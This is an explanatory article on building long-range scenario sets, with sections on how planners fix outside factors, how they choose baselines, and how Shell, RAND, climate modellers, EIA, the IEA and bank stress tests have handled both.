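# Building Long-Range Scenario Sets: Fixed Outside Factors, Baselines and Contrasting Cases

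## What a scenario is and how it differs from a forecast

Scenario planning is a method of preparing for a future that nobody can predict well. Planners describe several possible futures, work out what each would mean for their organisation, and look for decisions that make sense across them. Companies, governments and armed forces use it, often to look ten years or more ahead. *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty* (Chermack, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual product as a small set of contrasting scenarios, each covering a plausible future state and its possible effects on the organisation's surroundings.

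Forecasting is the more familiar alternative to building scenarios. Pierre Wack, who led scenario work at the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell in the 1970s, argued in *Scenarios* (Wack, 1985) that forecasts are dangerous because they are reasonably accurate more often than not. Forecasters mostly assume that tomorrow will resemble today, so they do well until a large change arrives, which is when a company needs them most. In one of Wack's examples, the median forecast of five prominent American forecasters in the summer of 1981 was that national output would grow by 2.1 per cent in 1982, but it fell by 1.8 per cent.

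### The basic terms

Spaniol and Rowland (2019), in *Defining scenario*, found a good deal of agreement on what a scenario is, despite decades of complaints that there is none. They searched the literature for the phrases "a scenario is" and "scenarios are" and kept 77 definitions. The recurring elements are a story or description, a possible and plausible future, forces outside the planner's control, and membership in a set of meaningfully different scenarios. Everyday usage is looser. Bishop, Hines and Collins (2007), in *The current state of scenario development*, observe that practitioners apply the word to almost any alternative future, whether or not anyone has written a story about it.

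In planning, a scenario describes one possible future based on stated assumptions. The future it describes need not be likely.

A family is about to borrow 200,000 euros over 25 years, at an interest rate that follows the market. The family doesn't control the rate or try to explain it, so the rate is an exogenous factor: an input that the planner sets from outside. The monthly payment is an endogenous outcome, because it is calculated from the inputs with the standard loan formula. The family can calculate the payment at several levels of the interest rate. If the rate is 4 per cent for the whole loan, the payment is 1,056 euros. At 7 per cent it is 1,414 euros, and at 2 per cent it is 848 euros.

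Each of those payments is a projection, which is the result a model gives for stated inputs, with no claim that the inputs will hold. A forecast is what someone expects to happen, with or without a probability. "The rate will probably be near 4 per cent five years from now" is a forecast, and in five years the family can check whether it came true. They can't check the projection this way, because 1,056 euros is the correct payment at 4 per cent even if the rate goes to 6 per cent.

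A scenario covers more than a single interest rate. Suppose inflation returns, the central bank responds, the mortgage rate settles at 7 per cent, and more expensive credit slows the building trade, where one of the parents works. The payment is then 358 euros a month higher than at 4 per cent, and the parent has lost the overtime that would have covered the increase. The family can learn from this scenario without expecting it to happen. They might compare it with a second scenario, in which a long slump keeps the rate at 2 per cent but makes both jobs insecure, and a third, in which the rate and the jobs stay as they are today. These three form a scenario set, a few scenarios that people build to read and use together.

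The third scenario is the baseline, the one the family compares the others with. The family's rule for choosing it is "no change from today". A more cautious family might choose "whatever the bond market now expects" and get a different baseline from the same facts, so planners need to state the rule. A baseline is a forecast only if the rule is to pick the most likely future.

### Three questions about the future

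*Scenario types and techniques* (Börjeson and colleagues, 2006) sorts scenarios by the question their users want answered. Predictive scenarios answer "What will happen?", which the family asks when it wonders where rates are heading. Exploratory scenarios answer "What can happen?", which it asks when it imagines the slump. Normative scenarios start from a target and answer "How can a specific target be reached?", which it asks when it works out how to be free of debt by 2040.

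Not everyone agrees that predictions count as scenarios. Börjeson and colleagues concede that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, who did much to establish the term, would have refused to call a prediction a scenario, but they include predictions because many practitioners use the word that way. *Building scenarios for environmental, nature and spatial planning policy* (2019), guidance from the Dutch environmental assessment agency PBL, defines scenarios to include desirable futures as well as possible ones.

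Long-range scenario sets that fix outside factors and compare contrasting cases with a baseline are exploratory. Börjeson's typology calls them "external" scenarios, in which the uncertainty lies in the planner's surroundings. The distinction from prediction is not sharp, though. FoAM's *scenario methods*, a practitioners' summary of the typology, lists "what if" scenarios as predictive, and a planner who fixes the outside factors and then asks what follows from them is asking a what-if question.

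### Herman Kahn and Shell

Kahn was a physicist at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that advised the American military, from 1947 to 1961. There he wrote out alternative paths by which a nuclear war with the Soviet Union might begin. According to Millett's *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios* (2014), Kahn insisted that these were hypothetical sequences of events and saw no use for probabilities in them. Spaniol and Rowland repeat a story that the humorist Leo Rosten suggested calling them "scenarios", after an old film-industry word for a screenplay, and that Kahn liked the name because it emphasised storytelling more than forecasting.

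*Scenario Planning and Nanotechnological Futures* (Farber and Lakhtakia, 2008) quotes the two questions that Kahn and Wiener wanted a scenario to answer: how a situation might come about step by step, and what each actor could do at each step to prevent it, divert it or help it along.

Kahn left RAND to found the Hudson Institute, where large companies came to learn the technique. In 1967 Wack and another Shell planner, Ted Newland, took part in an exercise there that looked ahead to the year 2000, according to *Ghost in a Shell* (2021), a history drawn from the company's scenario archive. Shell's own planning system at the time covered six years and assumed that existing trends would continue.

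The company's first full set, from 1971, had four scenarios. Scenario I was "surprise-free", and Wack's team took it almost unchanged from the old planning system. In Scenario II the oil-producing governments tripled their tax take when a pricing agreement came up for renegotiation in 1975, and economic growth suffered. In Scenario III growth was half as fast as in Scenario I. In Scenario IV oil lost business to coal and nuclear power. Wack thought that a surprise-free future rarely happens, but he considered it essential to the set because managers recognise their own outlook in it and are likely to reject the whole exercise if every scenario looks alien.

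Top management found nothing in the set to act on, so the planners tried again. In September 1972 they presented six scenarios in two families. In the A family, a disruption of oil supply in 1975 was followed by a private-enterprise solution, a government-led one, or no solution and an energy crisis. The B family assumed that enough oil would somehow appear, and the planners used it mainly to show managers how much they would have to believe for business to go on as usual. One B scenario, which became known as the "three-miracles" scenario, required exploration to succeed in every oil region at once, producing countries to run down their reserves to suit their customers, and no war, accident or surge in demand, because there would be no spare capacity to cover one.

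The Arab oil embargo came in October 1973. In its anniversary history, Shell (2013) credits the scenarios with leaving its decision makers "mentally prepared for the worst". This is the field's founding success story, and it usually gets too little scrutiny.

Shell's scenarios did include a supply crisis, but the details matched events less well than the legend suggests. In *A History of Energy and Societal Scenarios for a World in Transition*, Jefferson (2022), who became Shell's chief economist in January 1974, reports that the highest case in the January 1973 scenario book, "Energy Crisis", had oil reaching only $6.15 a barrel. His own best guess, which he had given privately to one of Shell's chairmen, was $10 to $12, and he writes that prices rose about as he expected. Wack recalled that his team regarded the disruption as certain by 1973, but a Shell planning paper from May of that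 year, cited by Jefferson, acknowledged that its oil-crisis scenario was "an extreme assumption". Wack also admitted that no more than a third of the company's critical decision centres were acting on the 1972 scenarios in the months after he presented them.

*Ghost in a Shell* mentions a BP study that also foresaw a supply constraint, as early as 1967. According to Jefferson, the same scenario work at Shell also led the company to buy half of a nuclear reactor business in 1973, an expensive venture that it gave up in 1981 after concluding that it could not build the reactor profitably.

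Even a perfect fit would prove little about the method. Nobody can observe how Shell would have fared in 1973 without scenarios, and firms whose scenarios missed the crisis had no reason to publicise them. The effect of the technique is also hard to separate from that of good oil analysts, or of the decentralised management that Wack himself thought helped the company adjust. Wack also had a stake in the method, since in 1988 he helped found the Global Business Network, a consultancy that taught scenarios to large companies. An article in Harvard Business Review (2013) argues that Shell-style scenario planning was never really about predicting the future. If so, the method should be judged by comparing people who use scenarios with similar people who do not, as later experiments have tried to do, rather than by a prediction that came half true.

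### The main schools of method

*The Origins and Evolution of Scenario Techniques in Long Range Business Planning* (Bradfield, Wright and colleagues, 2005) divides scenario methods into three schools, which Bishop and colleagues summarise.

In the Shell tradition, called "intuitive logics", a group picks the most important uncertainties, usually in workshops, and reasons out a few stories about how they could turn out. Chermack and colleagues call this the standard method.

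The French school, *la prospective*, began with Gaston Berger and Bertrand de Jouvenel and tends to focus on preferred futures. Michel Godet later added computer tools for analysing a problem's structure and the positions of the parties involved.

Olaf Helmer and Ted Gordon started the formal school, called "probabilistic modified trends", in the United States. Its practitioners extend a trend and adjust it for events that might alter it, or estimate how one event would change the chances of others.

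The categories overlap in practice. Bishop and colleagues count 23 variations of technique in the literature, and some of Godet's tools serve much the same purpose as the American ones.

### Tests of a good scenario

Reviewers tend to apply similar tests to scenarios from every school. *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026), a computer-science paper on generating scenarios automatically, collects the usual ones from the literature. The table explains these tests, with examples of failing them from the mortgage case.

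| Test | What it requires | A failure |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | The future can happen | The bank pays the family 20 per cent a year to keep the loan |
| Coherent | The assumptions can hold together | Inflation soars while the price of everything the family buys stays flat |
| Relevant | The content bears on the decision at hand | A careful account of future fishing quotas |
| Challenging | The future departs from what the user normally expects | The rate drifts from 4 to 4.2 per cent |
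| Differentiated (for the whole set) | The scenarios differ in structure and are more than variations on one base case | Rates of 3.8, 4 and 4.2 per cent, all with the same story |

The list varies between writers. Chermack and colleagues describe a study that also looked at transparency, creativity and comparability in the climate scenarios of 24 large Australian companies. Comparability matters to investors who want to set one firm's results against another's. Most of the firms gave few details of how they had built their scenarios.

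Good planners also deliberately include scenarios that fail the tests. Wack kept a surprise-free baseline, which challenges nobody, for the sake of the managers who believed in it. He included the three-miracles scenario because it was barely plausible. But he objected to sets that only put numbers on an obvious uncertainty, such as oil at $20 or $40 a barrel. The same objection would apply to the family's three interest rates without the stories about inflation and jobs.

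A scenario is plausible if a believable chain of causes leads from the present to the future it describes. As Abdelwahed and colleagues point out, this does not make that future likely, and it does not rank the scenarios in a set. People misread plausibility more often than any other test of a scenario, because in ordinary speech "plausible" can mean something close to "probable".

A scenario can become more convincing as it becomes less probable. If the family's high-rate scenario rests on five independent assumptions, each with a 70 per cent chance of holding, the chance that all five hold is 0.7 to the fifth power, or about 17 per cent. Adding a sixth may make the story more convincing by giving the reader another reason to believe it, but it lowers the probability to 12 per cent. In real scenarios the assumptions usually support one another, so the probability falls less steeply, but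 an extra condition can never raise it. The same arithmetic applies to Shell's three-miracles case. The company's exploration staff put the chance of finding the necessary oil at 30 per cent in each of four regions. If the regions are independent, the chance of finding it in all four is less than 1 per cent.

However, a low probability is a poor reason to leave a scenario out. The family may give the 7 per cent case one chance in ten and still borrow less because of it, since they could lose the house in that case. Whether planners should assign probabilities to their scenarios has long been disputed, and planners who do so can still consider too narrow a range of futures. In January 1971 Shell's planners produced a study with "A Probabilistic Approach" in its title. Jefferson notes that they apparently could not conceive of oil above $2.75 a barrel by 1975.

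## Deciding which factors to fix from outside

A company planning twenty years ahead can easily list fifty outside factors, whereas the family with the mortgage had only a few. The company's planners have to decide which factors to set from outside, which to calculate and which to ignore.

A hypothetical company flies small parcels by drone across one city region and is considering more depots. Before listing any factors, its planners write down the decision (how many depots to build by 2030), the user (the board, which approves the money), the place (the city and the towns around it) and the end year (2046). These answers shorten the list considerably. For instance, the planners can leave out flight rules in other countries because the company has no plans to fly there. A different user would need a different list, even for the same drones and city. The aviation authority would want to know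 about noise and collisions and have little interest in depots.

The end year is usually the hardest of these to choose. RIVM, the Dutch public health institute, says in its foresight guide that no clear-cut method exists. Little can change before a very near end year, while scenarios for a very distant one become speculative. RIVM suggests about 25 years for public health, where population ageing matters, and perhaps more than 50 for climate change, but it warns that even ten years can be difficult for technology. These limits conflict for the drone company, because a depot lasts twenty years or more and a drone design may last three. Its planners choose 2046 because of the depots and accept that they know little about the aircraft of the 2040s.

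### Sorting the factors

The standard scheme for sorting the list is XLRM, in which each letter stands for one bin. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes set it out in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (RAND, 2003) and used it to study how the world might combine economic growth with a healthy environment over the twenty-first century.

| Bin | What goes in it | In the RAND study | For the drone company |
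|---|---|---|---|
| X, exogenous uncertainties | Factors outside the decision makers' control that may affect whether their strategy works | Economic growth, population trends, the resilience of the environment | Growth of the parcel market, flight rules |
| L, policy levers | Near-term actions open to the decision makers | A pollution tax, later joined by targets for emissions | Number of depots, price of a delivery |
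| R, relationships | The ways in which the factors affect one another and the results | The equations of a computer model | Parcels in the market, times the share of routes permitted, gives the parcels open to drones |
| M, measures | The standards for judging the results | Gains in income per head, lifespan and environmental quality | Deliveries and profit in 2046 |

The M bin holds the outcomes and any weights for how much each one counts. The RAND team did not fix some of those weights, such as the weight given to rich countries relative to poor ones, because two people can agree on what will happen and still disagree about whether it is good.

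To fill the X bin, the team read the literature of the opposing camps and looked for the assumptions each side needed. Some writers thought the environment would soon limit growth, and others thought human ingenuity could overcome almost any such limit. They disagreed largely about whether pollution per unit of output would fall faster than output grew. If output grows by 3 per cent a year and pollution per unit falls by 2 per cent, total pollution rises by almost 1 per cent a year. If the two rates are swapped, it falls by about 1 per cent. Neither camp could prove its own pair of rates, so both pairs belonged in X. The drone company can similarly ask its most optimistic salesperson and a sceptical former regulator what assumptions their views depend on.

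In *Transportation Planning for Uncertain Times*, Lempert, Popper and Calvo Hernandez (2022) brought the scheme to the agencies that plan transport for American city regions. Their cases include a regional plan for Sacramento and a water-quality plan for Los Angeles. They argue that planning from a single prediction can end in deadlock, because people who dislike a plan attack the assumptions behind it. When a disputed number is treated as an outside factor (X) and given several values, the parties can discuss the plan without agreeing on the number.

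The RAND team listed future decision makers in its X bin, along with their information, values and capabilities. They are easy to overlook as an outside factor, but the drone company's present board has no control over the board of 2040, and neither board controls the people who will be running the aviation authority by then.

### Ranking by importance and uncertainty

Planners often use a checklist to avoid large gaps in their list of outside factors. RIVM's has six headings: demographic, economic, social and cultural, technological, environmental, and political. RIVM then ranks every factor twice, by how much it could change the outcome and by how uncertain its future course is. Wide disagreement among experts counts as a sign of uncertainty. Mind Tools, a management training company, describes the usual aim as finding the two or three factors that are both most important and most uncertain.

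For the drone company these are the growth of the parcel market and the share of routes on which drones may fly. The price of electricity is uncertain too, but electricity is such a small part of the cost of a delivery that the planners use one price throughout. The fee for registering an aircraft is small and stable, so they leave it out.

The number of adults in the region is important and fairly certain. Everyone who will be over 20 in 2046 is already alive, so only deaths and migration can change the total. McKinsey's *The use and abuse of scenarios* lists the size and structure of the population among the few highly predictable aspects of the future, with uncertainty only at the margin. Planners therefore use the same number of adults in every scenario. If the number varied, a reader who saw more deliveries in one scenario could not tell how much of the gap came from the flight rules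 and how much from a population difference that nobody expects.

This works less well for small places and long periods. A city that loses its main employer may also lose many of its adults, and by 2100 most adults will be people who have not been born yet. Hausfather (2026) reports in *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios* that climate researchers' middle projection of world population in 2100 rose by a billion, to 9.9 billion, between its original version and a 2024 update.

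The RAND team would object to any early pruning. They generated very large numbers of scenarios by computer and argued that including a few impossible futures does less harm than leaving out one that turns out to matter. That approach doesn't work for a board that will read three or four written scenarios, so somebody has to prune. But the planners can keep the list of rejected factors and return to it when they have their first results. The RAND team added to its own list as the work went on.

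### Turning a vague factor into an input

"Regulation" is too vague to put into a model. "Health care" is too, so RIVM replaces it with measurable quantities, such as spending or the number of general practitioners. Some concepts, such as quality of life, can't be measured directly, so planners have to find a proxy.

The drone company's planners first ask which part of regulation affects deliveries. Pilot licences and noise limits have some effect, but the rules on where drones may fly without a pilot watching them matter most. The company's planned routes each carry about the same number of parcels, so the planners define the factor as the share of those routes that the authority permits. They define the other factors in the same way and put them all in an input table.

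| Factor | Definition | Unit | Levels | Applies from | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market growth | Growth in parcels under 3 kg delivered in the region by any carrier | % a year | 2, 5 or 8 | 2027 | Past counts from the postal regulator; levels chosen by the planners |
| Routes permitted | Share of planned routes open to drones without a pilot watching | % of routes | 20, 40 or 70 | 2030 | The aviation authority's map of flight zones; levels from interviews with specialists |
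| Starting market | Parcels under 3 kg delivered in 2026 | Million | 10 | 2026 | Postal regulator |
| Adults | Residents over 20 | Million | 2.1 | 2046 | Central projection of the statistics office |

Each level should be defined concretely enough for a reader to dispute it. Here, 20 per cent means that drones may cross only farmland and water, 40 per cent adds industrial areas and main roads, and 70 per cent adds most of the suburbs. Two levels are enough for a factor that either happens or doesn't, such as a ban. More than four are rarely worth having because the number of combinations grows so quickly. Five factors with four levels each already give 1,024 combinations.

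The date when an outside factor changes matters as much as the level it reaches. If new rules open the suburbs to the company in 2030, it will have had seventeen years of business there by the end of 2046, compared with five if the same rules arrive in 2042. Every scenario uses the rules in force in 2026 until 2030.

The source column separates measurements from judgements. The postal regulator counted past parcels, but parcel numbers for 2040 can only be estimated, so the planners used their own judgement to set the upper level at 8 per cent.

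A good definition also prevents double counting. Growth in parcels already includes the parcels that new residents will order, so multiplying the market by population growth as well would count them twice. The planners use the number of adults only to check a growth rate, by working out how many parcels each adult would have to receive.

### Leaving out the policy under test

A factor can move from one bin to another when the user changes. Suppose the aviation authority uses the table to decide how many routes to open. It compares two scenarios, one with 8 per cent growth and 70 per cent of routes open, the other with 2 per cent growth and 20 per cent open. The first has far more flights, but the authority can't tell how many of them its own rules produced. The share of routes open is a lever for the authority, so it has to be removed from the inputs. The authority can then test every rule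 at each growth rate. The British government's recent AI scenarios leave out British policy for the same reason.

The most developed version of this practice is a set of common inputs for climate research called the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways, or SSPs. *A new scenario framework for climate change research* (O'Neill, Kriegler and colleagues, 2013) sets out the design. Each pathway has a written story and a set of numbers for the world and its large regions up to 2100. The designers first chose two results that matter for climate research: how hard it would be to cut emissions and how hard it would be to adapt to a changed climate. They then looked for combinations of population, income, technology and government that would produce each mix of the two.

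| Pathway | Cutting emissions | Adapting | The world it describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSP1, sustainability | Easier | Easier | Rapid progress in clean technology, less inequality |
| SSP2, middle of the road | Moderate | Moderate | Between SSP1 and SSP3 |
| SSP3, regional rivalry | Harder | Harder | Fast population growth, little trade, slow progress in energy technology |
| SSP4, inequality | Easier | Harder | Clean energy in the main emitting regions, slow development elsewhere |
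| SSP5, fossil-fuelled development | Harder | Easier | Fast growth on fossil fuels, good education, strong institutions |

The pathways don't include emissions or land use, because models calculate those from the inputs. They also exclude new climate policy and the effects of climate change, so that researchers can measure what difference each makes. To find out what a carbon tax would do in the SSP2 world, a researcher runs a model without the tax and then with it, and the comparison would fail if SSP2 already included one. Similarly, to estimate how many species warming will threaten, a researcher needs a starting point that excludes the effects of further warming.

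O'Neill and colleagues accept that this design may make the pathways implausible on their own, and describe them as hypothetical starting points for building scenarios. They also concede that it can be hard to separate climate policy from other policy. A pathway may include clean-air rules and energy-security measures, but a government that closes a coal plant to reduce smog also cuts its carbon emissions.

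By 2026 climate researchers had partly changed their approach. *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)* (Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026) sets out seven new emissions scenarios for the next round of climate modelling. The scenarios still draw on the SSPs for population, growth and technology, but Hausfather points out that none describes a world without climate policy. They start from current policies, which governments then keep, strengthen or roll back. Researchers can still measure the effect of a new policy by comparing a scenario that includes it with the one that freezes policy at its 2025 state.

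The new set still leaves out the damage that climate change does to farming, economic growth and the rest of society. Van Vuuren and colleagues explain that other researchers use the scenarios to estimate that damage and would count it twice if it were already included. The models that produce the scenarios also cover only some kinds of damage, so including it would give a partial and rather arbitrary account. They therefore judge the scenarios plausible only on the assumption that climate change has no impacts. That assumption is hardest to believe in the scenario with the highest emissions, where Hausfather calculates that the world is 3.3 degrees warmer in 2100 than in the late nineteenth century, yet the warming has no effect on economic growth.

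### When an outside factor responds to the outcome

Input tables go wrong mainly because planners fix a factor from outside although it depends on the outcome. Most planners make this mistake by accident, whereas climate modellers make a similar assumption knowingly and say so.

Suppose that drones have one serious accident in every 10 million flights. At 2 million flights a year, the region has one every five years, and the authority may leave its rules alone. At 20 million flights, it has two a year. A scenario with 8 per cent growth and 70 per cent of routes open therefore rests on the unstated assumption that the authority keeps the suburbs open until 2046 despite repeated accidents. Ignoring how the authority responds to the safety record makes the scenario that the board would most like to believe look better than it should. It may also make the pessimistic scenario too pessimistic,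 because a few years of safe flying over farmland could persuade the authority to open more routes.

Planners can catch most of these cases by checking whether each input would still hold if the largest outcome in the set occurred. Market growth doesn't quite pass this test either, since cheap drone delivery would lead people to order more. The RAND team handled a similar problem by defining its outside growth rate as the rate the economy would have without environmental damage or policies to prevent it. Their model then calculated how far such damage slowed growth. The drone planners can likewise define their growth rates of 2, 5 and 8 per cent to exclude any orders that drones bring in.

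For the flight rules, the simplest remedy is to write the response into the scenario with a date. The authority opens 70 per cent of routes in 2030, a drone kills someone in 2036, and from 2037 only 40 per cent are open. A board can follow that without equations. Two of the new climate scenarios work this way. In "High-to-Low", emissions stay high until the middle of the century, and then governments cut them so hard that net carbon dioxide emissions reach zero by 2100. Van Vuuren and colleagues suggest that governments might do this because of the impacts they had seen. "Medium-to-Low" has a gentler turn after 2040, partly for the same reason. Hausfather puts warming in 2100 at 2.8 degrees in High-to-Low, compared with 3.3 without the turn, and at 2.3 degrees in Medium-to-Low, compared with 2.9.

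When a planner sets the date of a response in advance, the date doesn't change with events in the scenario. The accident happens in 2036 whether the company is making 2 million flights a year or 20 million. The climate scenarios are also odd in that climate impacts change governments' minds in the story, but the models leave out the damage those impacts would do.

Putting the feedback into the model avoids this. Suppose the authority opens another 6 per cent of all routes each year and closes 4 per cent after each serious accident, and that drones would make 30 million flights a year if every route were open. With 70 per cent open, they make 21 million flights and have 2.1 accidents in an average year. The authority then closes 8.4 per cent of routes and opens 6 per cent, so the share falls. With 20 per cent open, there are 0.6 accidents a year, the authority closes only 2.4 per cent, and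 the share rises. Openings and closures balance at 50 per cent. If the rule starts in 2030, the 70 per cent share in the input table falls to about 53 per cent by 2046, and the 20 per cent share rises to about 46 per cent.

The planners now set the authority's reactions from outside, and the share of routes is an outcome. RAND's entry for future decision makers is useful here. In the older sustainability scenarios that the RAND team discusses, much of the difference between a tolerable future and a terrible one depends on whether people later in the century notice the warning signs and act on them.

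The feedback, though, replaces one doubtful number with three, for the accident rate, the openings and the closures, and the planners also have to guess the form of the rule. A real authority might ignore four accidents and ground every drone after the fifth. The RAND team found uncertain relationships harder to explore by computer than uncertain numbers. For a scenario set that a board will read once a year, a response with a set date is probably enough. A feedback is worth modelling if the decision depends on how fast the rules tighten.

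Planners can also nest scenario sets by treating a few scenarios for the world or the national economy as fixed and building local scenarios within each. O'Neill and colleagues intended the SSPs for this use, with a small number of global pathways setting the limits for more detailed regional ones. Nesting saves work and makes local studies easier to compare, but it is safe only if local events can't push the larger system from one scenario into another.

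In *Large-scale scenarios as ‘boundary conditions’*, Kemp-Benedict, Carlsen and Kartha (2019) propose a test for whether a planner can treat global scenarios as fixed. They divide the world into the planner, the near surroundings that the planner can influence, and the wider surroundings that the planner can't. Global scenarios can be treated as fixed if the near surroundings have only a weak effect on the wider ones, and if the scenarios are stable enough to withstand that effect. Jamaica passes the test because its neighbours in the Caribbean Community have little influence on the world economy. Denmark is a doubtful case because, although it has little influence by itself, it belongs to the European Union, which has a good deal.

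They tried the method on an invented world with three possible trade regimes, three security stances and four kinds of economic performance. Of the 36 combinations, four were internally consistent. When they added modest disturbances, the four merged into two, because each could easily turn into one of the others. They then built scenarios for an imaginary country and its region within those two global scenarios. This gave 15 combined scenarios, while analysing every level at once gave 18, and the ones it missed were minor. However, the relative weight of the scenarios changed a good deal, so the shortcut seems safer for identifying possible scenarios than for judging which are likely. One invented example can't show how well the method would work with real data.

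The drone company could reasonably take economic growth rates from a published set of national scenarios, since nothing it does will move the national economy. It can't fix the aviation authority's rules from outside in the same way, because the authority is part of the company's near surroundings and a single crash by one of the company's drones could change those rules.

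## Setting the baseline

The drone company's planners have levels for market growth and for the flight rules, and they now need one combination to compare the others with. For growth, they take 5 per cent a year, the average of the past ten years, which brings the market from 10 million parcels in 2026 to 26.5 million in 2046. Choosing a level for the flight rules is harder, because "baseline" has at least four meanings in planning.

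The rules in force in 2026 open 20 per cent of the company's planned routes. The aviation authority has published a strategy that would raise the share to 70 per cent in 2030. So far, though, the authority has opened only about 1 per cent of the routes each year. At that pace from 2030 onwards, the share would reach 37 per cent in 2046. Most of the specialists the planners interviewed expect 40 per cent from 2030, with industrial areas and main roads open and the suburbs still closed.

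| Rule for the baseline | Routes open in 2046 | Parcels open to drones in 2046 | Good for | What a reader may wrongly infer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current law held fixed | 20% | 5.3 million | Measuring the effect of a new law | The law will stay as it is |
| Announced policy carried out | 70% | 18.6 million | Seeing where official plans lead | The authority will do what it has announced |
| Past trend continued | 37% | 9.8 million | A quick reference that needs no view on politics | Whatever caused the trend will last |
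| Planner's most likely case | 40% | 10.6 million | Budgets and staffing | The case is probable |

The largest figure is three and a half times the smallest, although the market is the same size in all four.

The best rule for setting the baseline depends on the question. If the company wants to know what it would gain from new rules over industrial areas and main roads, it should start from current law. The gain is then 10.6 million parcels less 5.3 million, or 5.3 million. A baseline with 40 per cent of routes open already includes the change, so it would show no gain. The announced strategy is better for asking whether the authority could supervise all the flights its own plan would bring. The trend is convenient, but the authority may have opened the easiest routes first, in which case the pace will slow.

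The company needs its most likely case for a budget, but even the most likely case can be improbable. Three growth rates and three shares of routes make nine combinations. Suppose the planners give 5 per cent growth a 50 per cent chance, give 40 per cent of routes a 50 per cent chance, and treat the two as independent. Their combination is then the most likely of the nine, but it has only a 25 per cent chance of happening.

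### Current law in the American energy outlook

The US Energy Information Administration (EIA), the federal agency for energy statistics, projects American energy use to 2050 in its Annual Energy Outlook. For the central case, EIA freezes laws and regulations at a cut-off date, takes economic growth from an outside forecaster, and generally assumes that technology and markets keep developing much as they have. In EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook 2026* (2026), the cut-off is December 2025 and the economy grows by 1.7 per cent a year.

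EIA called this baseline the Reference case until 2026, when it changed the name to "Counterfactual Baseline" but kept the method. According to a footnote, it did so because readers had often mistaken the Reference case for the agency's preferred, safest or most likely case. EIA had contributed to the confusion by describing its figures as "business-as-usual trend projections" in its *Annual Energy Outlook Retrospective Review*, which covers editions up to 2008.

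The rule has a large effect on some results. In the cases that keep the vehicle emission standards the government adopted in 2024, as the baseline does, battery electric vehicles make up about 40 to 46 per cent of the cars and light trucks on American roads in 2050. In the cases without those standards, the share is about 18 per cent. EIA published both results, and its *AEO2026 Release Presentation* (2026) told readers not to take the second as a judgement on how likely the regulations were to change.

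The cut-off date matters too. For the 2025 edition, EIA counted laws only up to December 2024, the American Public Power Association reported. The One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a July 2025 tax law that ended federal credits for clean vehicles early, fell between the two cut-offs. Comparing the two baselines therefore mixes the effect of that law with the effects of a year of new data and changes to the model.

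### Two baselines from the International Energy Agency

The International Energy Agency (IEA) offers two reference scenarios in its annual World Energy Outlook. IEA's *Scenarios in the World Energy Outlook 2025* (2025) explains that the Current Policies Scenario is based on laws and measures that governments have already enacted. For the Stated Policies Scenario, the agency adds plans that governments have signalled but not yet turned into law, after judging whether markets, infrastructure and finance would allow them. Both scenarios use the same population and economic growth.

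Stated Policies thus reflects announced policy only in part. The Announced Pledges Scenario instead assumed that every country would meet its energy and climate targets in full and on time. The IEA left it out in 2025 because many countries had yet to update their targets.

A baseline built on "current policy" still requires a decision about what happens when a policy expires. Japan's efficiency standards aim to cut the fuel use of new cars from 5 litres per 100 kilometres in 2016 to about 4 litres in 2030, and both IEA scenarios include that improvement. After 2030, new cars stay at about 4 litres in the Current Policies Scenario but continue to improve in Stated Policies, to about 3 litres in 2050. EIA instead lets a policy with an end date expire. If Congress had passed a tax credit that ended in 2030, EIA's baseline would drop it that year, while the IEA's Current Policies Scenario would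 keep it.

The IEA's scenarios differ in more than policy. In the Current Policies scenario, the agency also assumes that weak grids, scarce finance and similar obstacles slow the spread of new technology, often to below its recent pace. The IEA therefore thinks "business as usual" is a misleading name for that scenario. Business as usual would mean that solar panels and electric cars keep spreading quickly where they already are.

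The IEA dropped the Current Policies Scenario from the 2020 edition and restored it in 2025, and accounts of its reasons differ. The agency says it dropped the scenario amid turmoil in energy markets and rapid policy changes during the Covid-19 pandemic, and saw merit in returning to it once the pandemic and the energy crisis that followed were over. New Energy World reported that the agency's director, Fatih Birol, explained the return differently at the launch, saying that governments' policies now diverged so much that policymakers needed new scenarios as a framework. Carbon Brief's *IEA: Fossil-fuel use will peak before 2030* (2025) attributes the return to pressure from the Trump administration.

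The 2026 edition, published on 19 November, includes a chapter on the scenario, *The Current Policies Scenario* (IEA, 2026). The agency kept the scenario in a year when the Hormuz crisis created "profound uncertainty", a phrase from the outlook quoted in *IEA: ‘Largest energy shock in history’ is ‘turbocharging’ electrification* (Evans, 2026). Since the agency kept a scenario based on enacted law despite that shock, turmoil alone is a weak explanation for dropping one in 2020. That doesn't prove that politics brought it back. Either way, policymakers have good reason to want a current-law case, because without one nobody can see how much of an outcome depends on plans that governments have yet to enact.

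Readers of both scenarios tend to treat them as forecasts. The Institute for Energy Research, an American advocacy group, wrote that in the Current Policies Scenario the IEA "expects" oil use to reach 113 million barrels a day by 2050. Axios' *Influential study sees momentum ebbing on cutting global CO2 emissions* (2025) reported that growth in oil demand ends this decade under Stated Policies. The IEA can't expect both, and its *Context and scenario design* states that none of the scenarios is a forecast. Carbon Brief also used "expects" for 2.5 degrees of warming this century, but added the condition that governments implement their stated policies.

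Comparing baselines from different organisations is harder still. Resources for the Future, a research institute in Washington, collects the main energy outlooks each year. In its *Global Energy Outlook 2026* (2026), projected growth in natural gas use between 2024 and 2050 ranges from 7 or 8 per cent in scenarios by the energy companies Equinor and Total to 56 per cent in the reference cases of ExxonMobil and a Japanese institute. Some of that gap comes from real disagreement about gas and some from different rules, but the headline figures don't show how much comes from each.

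### The expected case in bank stress tests

American bank regulators use something close to an expected case as their baseline. Each year the Federal Reserve, the central bank, tests whether large banks could keep lending to households and businesses in a severe recession (Federal Reserve, *2026 final supervisory stress test scenarios*, 2026). Its proposed 2026 baseline used figures for economic activity, inflation and interest rates similar to those in the September 2025 Blue Chip consensus, a survey of private forecasters (Federal Reserve, *2026 scenario review of comments*).

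The regulators contrast this baseline with a "severely adverse" case, in which unemployment peaks at 10 per cent, house prices fall by about 30 per cent and commercial property values by 39 per cent. Those figures come from regreport.info's *Fed keeps current stress capital buffer for 2026 round of tests* (2026). Another regulator, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, says the severe case "is not a forecast", as quoted in regreport.info's *Agencies release stress test scenarios with 28 variables for ’26* (2026).

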